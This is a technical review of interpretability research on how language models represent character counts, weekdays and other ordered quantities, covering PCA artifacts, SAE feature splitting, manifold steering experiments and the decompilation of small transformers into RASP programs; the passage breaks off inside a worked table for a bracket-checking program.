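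Since each feature fades in as the previous one fades out, their sum should move gradually from one direction to the next and trace a curve. To see this curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations in layer 2 at each of the 150 counts and applied PCA to the averages. Six components account for 95% of the variation. A plot of the first three looks like a helix, and a plot of the next three shows a more complicated twist. The researchers then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, with two or three active at a time. The result closely follows the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

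The curve also has ripples. Activations for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, but as the counts get further apart, the directions become partly opposite and then slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of dimensions. Placing the counts on a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish, would require enormous activations at the far end. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth in six dimensions is a compromise. The same ripples appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the others. The ripples are therefore probably a by-product of packing and may not serve any function.

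None of this establishes that Haiku uses the curve, so the researchers intervened on it. When they removed the leading components from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for some other count c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

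The researchers made this change in three neighbouring layers, on the last two tokens. Making it within the six dimensions alone was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. This is good evidence that the model reads its character count from those six dimensions, at least at the counts for which they had averages.

Haiku has a second curve for the line width, and certain attention heads compare the two. In the ordinary activation space, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. The weights of one of these heads transform both curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a similarity of almost 1. The head therefore responds when the line is nearly full. It would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads have different offsets, and the heads'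 combined output separates the two cases.

### What the plots convey without the text

A reader who saw only the figures would learn a fair amount, though not how to interpret all of it:

| Plot | What a reader can see | What the text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves of the ten features | Each feature covers a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen | The heights are averages over many texts |
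| Two projections with three components each | Neighbouring counts lie side by side on a twisting curve | Both pictures show the same curve, and together they hold 95% of the variation |
| Similarity between every two counts | Faint stripes run beside the diagonal | The stripes come from packing many counts into few dimensions |
| Prediction error after removing components | The error rises sharply only at line breaks | Which components the researchers removed, and from which layer |

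The plots of averages make the count look more exact than it is. A classifier trained to read the count from individual activations was typically off by about five characters.

A picture of the counting curve also wouldn't suggest one of the paper's more surprising results. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. By studying what else the heads do, the researchers found that some of those that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to this marker. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example disrupted the prediction of a line break, to which Haiku had given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

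### The same curve in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a reproduction by Sinii and Balagansky, looks for the curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. At every layer, they also trained a linear probe, a regression that predicts the character count from individual activations. They then applied PCA to the average activation at each count.

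| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variation in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

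Larger models did not always predict more of the breaks. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of them, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains the difference.

The probe scores do not track this skill closely. Pythia-160m has a higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer breaks, and Gemma-3-4B has a low R² although its model family predicts breaks well. A linear probe looks for a single direction along which the count increases steadily, so it can score poorly when the count lies along a curve. It can also score well on a curve. In Haiku, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model stores the count along a line.

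The shares in the last column are also easy to misread because they describe average activations, and averaging removes most of the scatter between individual tokens. Gemma-3-4B, for example, has the highest share in the table, but its probe accounts for less than half of the variation in position.

T-Tech then searched published SAEs for Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2 for the features whose average activation varies most with position. Many of these features have hill-shaped tuning curves, as in Haiku. One feature in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2 near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma-2, the directions of the selected features together reproduce most of the curve. GPT-2's features are less tidy and reproduce it less well.

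These features already had automatic prose labels. T-Tech found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position, although it gives no count of the failures. This is unsurprising, because an explainer is given words, and "62 characters into the line" is not a property of any word. A line of 150 characters is about 33 tokens, so a 32-token snippet, the length that Paulo and colleagues use, might not include the previous line break.

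### Why one curve becomes many features

The location and width of a tuning curve's peak depend partly on the SAE, even when the curve peaks at 62 characters and looks like a detector for that position.

The strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so two features can reach only points that lie between their directions. Covering a whole circle takes at least three features, each active on part of it. Sparsity favours splitting the circle further. If two features are at right angles, rebuilding a point of length 1 halfway between them takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A third feature pointing directly at the point would need a strength of only 1. If training penalises total strength, using the third feature lowers the penalty. If training instead limits how many features can be active, using one feature in place of two allows another to be active. An SAE with thousands of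 spare features can therefore lower its training loss by using many of them on one curve.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. They trained SAEs that differed in how many features could be active at once. With about four, a small fixed group of features covered each shape. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated groups of features, and with more, redundant features were active at every point. Changing this setting therefore changed the tuning curves, even though the shapes stayed the same.

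In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the SAEs split the years into two kinds of features. Some respond to the last digit, so they are active every ten years, and others carry information about the decade. A plot of a last-digit feature from 1980 to 1989 would show a single hill, and only a longer axis would show that it repeats.

A tuning curve plotted against one quantity can fail to show that a feature also depends on another. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are all active when the character count is between about 20 and 45. One is active at any line width, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active near the end of the line. Their tuning curves would look much the same if plotted against character count alone.

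Still, the split is not always arbitrary. Crosscoders of different sizes divided Haiku's counting curve into features with very similar ranges, and the ranges gradually widened in each case. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line acts as an anchor.

To see the curve, a reader needs the tuning curves of the whole group on one plot, and finding the group is hard. Features from the same curve need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups they already knew by comparing directions. They did better by looking at which features are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active overall. With this method they recovered the known curves for temperature and colour, and found a new one that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

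### How PCA makes waves out of a steady drift

Projecting all the activations avoids the splitting problem, but PCA produces arcs and waves from almost any smoothly changing quantity, even if the network represents nothing as a cycle.

Suppose that four units count from 0 to 4 by switching on one after another and staying on. Nothing repeats, and no unit ever switches off. PCA gives these coordinates:

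| Count | Activations | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.97 | 0.44 |

The plot is U-shaped and captures 84% of the variation. The first component captures the largest contrast, between low and high counts. The second must be uncorrelated with the first, and the largest remaining contrast is between the two ends and the middle. If t runs from 0 at the start of the sequence to 1 at the end, component n follows cos(nπt), so the first component is half a wave, the second a full wave and the third a wave and a half. With hundreds of units instead of four, the first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variation. Their total of 83% is higher than the share captured by the first three components of GPT-2's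 average activations. A large share in three components is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special compact code for position.

The U accurately shows how the points lie when seen from that angle. But it would be a mistake to read the bend as part of a cycle, or to conclude from their equal heights that 0 and 4 are similar, since those two counts are the furthest apart of all.

Neuroscientists have run into this repeatedly. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which are waves that PCA produces from data without any. Smoothness in time or space is enough to cause them. So is a set of signals that are shifted copies of each other. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the second case. Suppose that every neuron i has the same bell-shaped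 response z, scaled by aᵢ and shifted by a small time τᵢ. Then

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of z. The slope of a bell is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like a wave. PCA reports it as a second component, although there is only one signal. The overlapping hills of the counting features are also shifted copies of roughly one shape, so PCA would draw waves from them whatever the model did with the count.

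In Karkada and colleagues' theory, words for historical years also produce waves, although years do not form a cycle. Unlike the waves for months, these do not fit evenly into the range, so the loop stays open. On a flat plot, the loops for months and years can look alike apart from the gap.

The expected waves are a useful baseline because departures from them may carry information. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a network trained on nuclear physics. In phantom waves, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves account for more of the variation. The network's leading components for proton numbers instead separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness cannot explain this, because neighbouring numbers end up on opposite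 sides. It also cannot explain the short periods in GPT-J's number helix.

In Gurnee and colleagues' own analysis, plain waves account for nearly as much of the variation in Haiku's counting curve as the same number of principal components, with a gap of at most 10%. The helix-like picture therefore adds little to the argument that Haiku counts in a particular way, which depends on the interventions and on the alignment inside the attention heads.

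Independent measurements can also support a shape that PCA alone would leave in doubt. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how small transformers change during training. The paths have turning points, but PCA also produces turning points from random walks. The paper treats one such trend as meaningful only because the models' error on unfamiliar inputs changed in a matching way.

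A U-shaped projection can also hide a second quantity. *Manifold learning* (2023) describes how methods related to PCA can miss the width of a long, thin strip of points, because the second component often repeats the first at twice the frequency. The points then fall on a parabola, although the data vary in two dimensions.

PCA can hide real loops too. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, re-examined a dataset of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, which had appeared to show a cluster in a published PCA plot. Marchetti used persistent homology, which joins points at growing distances and records which holes last, and found a ring with no clear clusters. t-SNE, which draws flat maps that keep near neighbours together, gave the same result.

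### Does the counting curve go round?

T-Tech tested whether its projections rotate steadily. For each position in the line, it calculated the point's angle around the centre of the plot of the first two components. In Llama, the angle grew by 1.94° per character on average, and 99.2% of the steps went in the same direction. A straight line fitted to the angles had an R² of 0.983 and implied a full turn every 154.7 characters. T-Tech notes that this matches the line width of 150.

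The following check is this report's own calculation. A plain U-shaped curve, (cos πt, cos 2πt), starts at (1, 1), passes through (0, −1) halfway along the line and ends at (−1, 1). It turns through 270° around the centre without closing. The table shows the results of T-Tech's test on this curve, with 149 steps between the first and last positions.

| Curve | Total turn | Average step | Step from fitted line | Fitted period | R² |
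|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cycle of 150 characters | 358° | 2.40° | 2.40° | 150 | 1 |
| Plain U | 270° | 1.81° | 2.13° | 169 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 289° | 1.94° | 2.33° | 154.7 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 283° | 1.90° | 2.33° | 154.2 | 0.98 |

A U-shaped curve with no cycle thus passes the test with a slightly higher R² than Llama. Its fitted period is also close to the line width, and would be at any width, because the U always spans the whole range the researcher samples.

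The two estimates of speed are more informative. They would agree for a steady rotation, but in Llama the fitted step is 20% larger than the average step. On the U it is 18% larger, because the angle hardly changes near the two ends. However, a few unusual activations at the start of a line could also cause such a gap, because the average step depends only on the first and last positions.

The formula that Karkada and colleagues give for open sequences supports the same conclusion. It predicts that the first two components turn through 233° to 290°, depending on how quickly similarity falls with distance. The rotations that T-Tech reports, for four models, are also within this range, at 262° to 289°. The comparison is rough, because the formula puts at most 83% of the variation in three components, while Llama has 97%. Still, these measurements do not show that any of the models represents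 position as a cycle.

Wrapping the same documents at 300 characters would help to show whether the curve is a real cycle or a U. A real cycle of about 155 characters would go round almost twice in each line, while a U would still turn through roughly 270° and its fitted period would double. Narrower lines would be less useful because PCA centers the data on the average of the sampled points, and half of a true circle turns through 245° around its own average, which is close to the U's 270°.

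A cycle that always stretched to fit the line would look like a U in this test. To tell them apart, a researcher could measure the distance, in all dimensions, between the average activations at the start and end of a line. These would be close together in a cycle and far apart in a U.

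## Intervention tests of whether a fitted curve means anything between its points

A line drawn through 150 averages, one for each character count, adds little to the points themselves. With only seven averages, one for each day of the week, most of the line lies where nobody has measured anything. Unlike a list of seven labelled points, a formula or spline for the weekdays therefore relies on the continuous manifold assumption of Gupta and colleagues, that points between observed values represent intermediate values. The model may instead have seven separate states that the curve only connects.

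### The discovery of the weekday and month circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles while searching for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at projections of the results. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, three showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around its own circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

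They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, so a model can have both the weekday and month circles and still be unable to do the task.

To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle, the researchers moved the activation on the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The models evidently read the starting day from the circle. The test doesn't show that they add by rotating around it, and Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B adds in base 10 instead.

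Engels and colleagues also placed Mistral's activation at points across the disc, out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer at each. The answer depended mainly on the angle. But the top answer is always one of seven days, so the map would show seven sectors whether the model's behaviour changed gradually or abruptly at their borders.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their main data contain nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate points, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected Mistral's layer 30 activations onto the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next, which they took as evidence that the circle respects a continuous notion of time. However, they only plotted the activations, and did not intervene on them or compare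 them with those for phrases unrelated to time.

Explaining the circle also does not require a continuous quantity. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from how often pairs of month names appear together, and text has no names for the points between months.

### Manifold steering

The strongest case for fitted curves comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues. They compared a curve in Llama 3.1 8B's activations with a second curve in its outputs. For weekdays, the procedure was as follows:

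1. Ask 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and record the activation at layer 28 of 32, on the last token before the answer.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, and average those with the same correct answer. This gives seven centroids.
3. Fit a closed spline through the centroids in activation space.
4. For each question, record the probabilities of the seven days, with an eighth entry for all other tokens. Average these in the same way, take the square root of each entry and fit a second closed spline through the results.
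5. Steer the model along the first spline and compare its outputs with the second.

The square roots in step 4 allow the researchers to use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

d(p, q) = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² / 2)

Suppose the model gives 90% probability to the correct day and 5% to each neighbouring day. The distance between the outputs for Monday and Tuesday is then 0.76, between Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and between Monday and Thursday 1. If the model were always certain, every pair of days would be at distance 1 and the outputs would have no circular order. The circle in the outputs comes from the small probabilities the model gives to nearby days.

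Before steering, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether distances in the two spaces agree. They correlated distances along the output curve with distances along the activation curve, and then with straight-line distances between the same activations. They did this for weekdays, months, letters and people's ages:

| Task | Number of values | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
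|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters (C to Z) | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages (10 to 100) | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the values when they fitted those splines, and distance along a curve is the sum of the steps in that order. If 24 letters are one unit apart on one curve and the gaps on the other alternate between one unit and two, the distances still correlate at 0.999. Even randomly scattered centroids should produce a high correlation if a spline passes through them in alphabetical order, since the gaps between them would be roughly equal in a space with many dimensions.

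The weekday figure includes extra points between the days, but the researchers took these from the two splines. These points therefore compare one fitted curve with another and are no evidence of how the model would respond to an activation between two days.

The steering experiments provide evidence that the fitted curve is meaningful between its points. For each pair of days, the researchers moved the activation from one day's centroid to the other's in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, words other than days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

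At each step they also measured how far the output was from the nearest point on the output curve. For weekdays, these distances added up to 0.34 when steering along the spline and 0.93 when steering in a straight line. Across the four tasks, steering along the spline kept the output 2.8 times closer to the curve on average.

They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. The paths they found resembled the activation spline, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

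These results are good evidence against steering in straight lines, but weaker evidence that the curve means anything between its points. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 90% of the way out from the centre, so the line and the arc nearly coincide. The midpoint of a line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the way out. The spline's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from distant pairs, where the straight line passes near the centre. A path of short straight lines from each day to the next would also avoid the centre, so it would be a stronger baseline for the spline.

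Steering along the spline changes only 64 dimensions of the prompt's activation and keeps the rest, whereas straight-line steering overwrites the whole activation. This could explain some of the difference in their outputs.

The standard of naturalness itself depends on the assumption. The output curve passes through seven averages and is interpolated between them, just as the activation curve is. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, describes seven clusters in each space and says that a step along the output curve shifts probability from one day to its neighbour. So halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, the model divides its answer between the two days, which is different from representing Tuesday evening.

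### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues directly tested the gaps between a curve's fitted points. Their first experiment builds on a finding from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), in which Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved a language model's activations in a straight line from those for one prompt to those for another. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very", the output hardly changed near either end of the line and jumped in between. For similar prompts, it changed at a nearly steady rate. The jumps became sharper as models grew or trained for longer.

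If the weekdays are separate states, the model should respond little to small changes in activation near each day and more to those between days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 sentences for each day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They fitted a closed spline through each day's average activation, as in manifold steering, but moved the activation on the day's name at layer 2 and measured the effect on the final full stop at layer 28. As they moved the activation around the spline at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

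They then measured the effect of tiny nudges at points on the ring, inside it and outside it. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The low-sensitivity regions also stretched inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, on the ring itself:

| Direction of the nudge | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
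|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect along the ring is large in two of the three models, and it produces the steps. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work, including Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation plateaus* (2025), for the idea that activations from ordinary inputs lie in regions of low sensitivity, so that high sensitivity suggests an unnatural activation. By that measure, shown in the last row, the gaps in Llama are only 12% more sensitive than the days, and in GPT-2 XL they are no different. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

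They also checked whether the pattern came simply from the model having seven words for days. When they removed those words from the possible outputs, the overall effect shrank but the seven peaks remained.

### Looking for inputs that fall between the days

Sensitivity is indirect evidence. The more telling experiments look for text whose activations lie in the gaps.

Time of day is the obvious candidate for what the points between days represent. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and reproduced the shift that Engels and colleagues had seen, with early times towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented the whole week at a uniform scale, each hour would take up about 2.1°, so the largest shift would correspond to only about three hours.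 Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far.

Llama does represent the time, but 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lies outside the plane of the weekdays. To find out which part the model uses, the researchers took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. If the ring encodes time, moving the activation halfway to the next day along it should add about 12 hours, but this changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same length off the ring, in the direction that separates late prompts from early ones, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper because it rules out that the intervention was too small to matter.

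Uncertainty is a more promising candidate, because manifold steering produces divided answers in the gaps. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the wording favoured one of them. At the final full stop, activations mostly stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. As the wording became more even, their radius shrank by 21% to 27%, but they did not move further round the ring. The average activation for evenly worded prompts could fall between the two spokes, where few individual activations lie, so a plot of averages would suggest an intermediate state that rarely occurs.

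For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly, so the result is clear only for days two or three apart. This limits what the test shows about the curve, because the gaps it crosses are between neighbouring days.

In the manifold-steering paper, Wurgaft and colleagues gave the larger Llama 3.1 70B bigger numbers of days to add, which made its answers less certain. The average activations for each range of numbers formed a separate circle, and the circles stacked into something like a cylinder. Here too, greater uncertainty moved the activations off the original circle.

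Finally, Gupta and colleagues searched 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. The gaps between days seemed full at first, because activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the ring.

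This search could miss phrases like "Monday evening", because "evening" comes after "Monday" and so cannot affect the activation on it. Later tokens might carry the combined meaning, although the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size on those tokens.

### Why one study found smooth changes and the other found steps

The two steering experiments used the same model and the same kind of spline. Gupta and colleagues also repeated their test on the prompts from the manifold-steering study, which makes it possible to work out which of the other differences matter:

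| | Manifold steering | Main spokes test | Repeat with the other study's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What day is two days after Monday?" | "On Monday, she missed her train." | "What day is two days after Monday?" |
| Token and layer steered | Last token, layer 28 | Named day, layer 2 | Both, in separate runs |
| Readout | Probabilities of the days at the answer | Output and layer 28 activation at the full stop | Probabilities of the days at the answer |
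| Change along the curve | Smooth | Steps | Smooth at layer 28, steps at layer 2 |

Steering at layer 2 produces steps whether the seven days have 74% of the probability, as they do at the point where the model must answer, or 2%, as they do after the full stop in the other prompts. So neither the prompt nor the readout causes the steps.

The remaining difference is where the researchers intervened, since both the layer and the token changed. At layer 2, they steered the day named in the question. At layer 28, they steered the answer, whose circle appears at the last token only after the addition. The two experiments therefore test different circles. Steering the named day worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and had stopped working by layer 22, while steering the last token had no effect until layer 18.

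Even separate states should produce a smooth change at layer 28. Few layers remain, so moving the activation steadily changes each possible answer's score fairly steadily. Suppose Tuesday's score starts 4 points above Wednesday's and ends 4 points below. At five evenly spaced steps, Tuesday's share of their combined probability is 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. Any two answers, even unrelated words, would show the same gradual shift. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can exaggerate or suppress differences, as Janiak and colleagues found when their jumps were sharper after the first layer than after the seventh.

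The measurements therefore don't conflict. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both the smooth response at layer 28 and the small shifts with time of day. The two groups still disagree about how to interpret these results. Wurgaft and colleagues regard the fitted curve as a core part of the model's representation, while Gupta and colleagues regard the weekdays as seven states in a circular arrangement. For weekdays, the seven-state interpretation has better support, mainly because of the tests on time and uncertainty.

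The steps are weaker support, because they appear between dissimilar prompts in general. Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same layer 2 test on a quantity with real intermediate values, such as colour, which they leave to future work. If colours also produced steps, the test would do little to show whether a representation is continuous. The time-of-day experiments used Llama, so the shift in Mistral could still be larger, or Mistral could use it.

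### When to draw the line

A table, a plot and an equation can all describe these seven averages, but they do not make the same claims:

| Description | Claim about the seven days | Claim about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Table with seven rows | Each day has a particular activation | None |
| Plot of seven dots | The same, as far as two dimensions can show it | None |
| Dots joined by a spline | The same as the dots | Every intermediate value has a particular activation |
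| Circle equation | The days are evenly spaced and equally far from the centre | Every intermediate value has a particular activation |

A circle equation that spaces the days evenly can misplace even the days themselves. It would put neighbours 51° apart, which is fairly close to the 44° to 60° in Llama. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), a small reproduction on Gemma-2-2b, found less even spacing. The shortest gap took up 5% of the fitted loop and the longest 25%, where even spacing would give 14% each. A spline would fit those points exactly.

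An equation may still be useful when the curve means nothing between its points. A circle requires three lists of numbers, one for its centre and two for directions, while the table requires seven, one for each value of d. Adding "d = 0, 1, …, 6" to the formula keeps the description compact and removes the claim about d = 2.5.

A researcher needs two kinds of evidence to justify drawing a curve between the measured points. First, inputs with intermediate values should produce activations near the positions the curve predicts, and changing the value should move the activations further than irrelevant changes in wording do. Second, when the researcher sets the activation to an intermediate position on the curve, early enough that much of the model's computation remains, the model should behave as it would for the intermediate value, rather than mix its behaviours at the two neighbouring points.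 Moving the activation equally far off the curve is a useful control.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) samples points all along fitted splines, including between the fitted points, and steers models with them. Splines did about as well as the best other steering methods where they applied, though no method consistently beat prompting the model. The scoring checks, among other things, whether the generated text is about the right concept. But a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would get full marks on that check for a sentence about either day, so the test cannot distinguish seven states from a continuum.

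Temperature and colour are better candidates for a line. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages for different temperatures and colours, and found that the model's descriptions of temperature and its names for numerical colour codes changed smoothly and predictably. The strongest result would be a point between "freezing" and "hot" that makes the model write "mild", since neither end would produce that word.

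The video model of a car in a valley comes closest to meeting both requirements. Its training frames show the car at positions throughout the valley, and the researchers fitted the curve to averages from up to 100 narrow ranges of position. An activation partway along the curve produces a picture of the car partway up the hill. The causal tests of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku used a measured average at each count, and the line there only has to join neighbouring whole numbers. On present evidence, a plot of weekdays should show seven dots, with a line only if the caption explains that it marks calendar order.

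## Programs extracted from small trained transformers

A program has to spell out the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. A plot of points or a fitted curve can show where the model stores a quantity, but not those steps. For the program to explain the model, its steps should also correspond to parts of the model, so that a researcher can test a line of code by intervening on the matching part.

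RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language with this property for transformers. Bau Lab's *RASP* explains that a *select* operation chooses positions in a text by comparing them, and an *aggregate* operation averages a value over those positions. Together they approximate an attention head. An *element-wise* operation applies one function separately at each position, as an MLP does. For example, a program can find the letter before each letter by selecting the previous position and aggregating the letter there.

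A compiler called Tracr turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that implements it. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes using Tracr to produce pairs of programs and weights, from which a second model could learn to recover programs from weights. But Tracr builds its weights to mirror a program, whereas ordinary training may produce a network that no short program describes.

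### From weights to code

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recover programs from normally trained models. They trained small transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, each on a single task. Their dialect of RASP starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number. A *select* line scores pairs of positions with a matrix A:

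score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here i is the position that receives information, s is a position that may supply it, and q and k are variables. *Aggregate* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average. A *project* line converts a variable into scores for the next token.

The first step is to rewrite the whole model in this language. The obstacle is layer normalisation, which divides each activation list by its own standard deviation. The list is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and the divisor depends on all of them, so the contributions cannot pass through separately. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a constant:

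(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the list, γ and β are learned, ε prevents division by zero, and γ′ absorbs the constant. If this replacement leaves the model's outputs unchanged, a program in the paper's language can provably reproduce the model exactly.

That program is very long because it includes every route that information can take. Each attention head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, so four heads turn each variable into five. Splitting the MLP into single-variable functions then doubles the total. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of *select* lines, which pair variables, by about a hundred. For models with four heads per layer, the paper's formula gives 56 lines for one layer, 2,016 for two, 165,616 for three and 16,201,616 for four.

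The second step shrinks the program. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. A closed connection carries a constant instead of information about the input. They prune whole components first, then routes, then pairs of variables, so they never have to write out the full program. Finally, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with one from a short library, such as "same token", "previous position" or "keep only the largest entry".

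The result is scored by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts. A score of 90% is a success. Everything outside the program carries only constants, so the test intervenes on the whole model at once. However, the method also fits the constants and some of the functions to the model's outputs, so a high score is stronger evidence that the program computes the same answers as the model than that it computes them in the same way.

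For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the programs extracted from the one-layer and four-layer models shrank from 56 lines and 16 million lines, respectively, to three lines each. Both three-line programs average the tokens, use the averages as scores and convert the scores to probabilities.

### A bracket checker in four lines

Another recovered program checks brackets. The input is a string of "(" and ")" with at most four brackets open at once. At every position, the model must say which symbols may come next, including the end of the string. With its variables renamed, the program is:

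```
shares  = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
verdict = element_wise_op(shares)
scores  = project(inp=verdict, op=(inp==out))
allowed = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line has an empty selector, so it gives equal weight to everything read so far. The result is the share of each symbol, including a start marker that occurs once. The second line applies a learned function to these shares, and the last two turn its outputs into a yes or no for each symbol. By running the learned function on sample inputs, Huang and colleagues worked out its rule:

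- "(" is allowed if the number of "(" minus the number of ")" is less than 4 times the number of start markers.
- ")" is allowed if there are more "(" than ")".
- The end is allowed if the two numbers are equal.

On the input "(())" the program runs as follows:

| Read so far | Share of start | Share of "(" | Share of ")" | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
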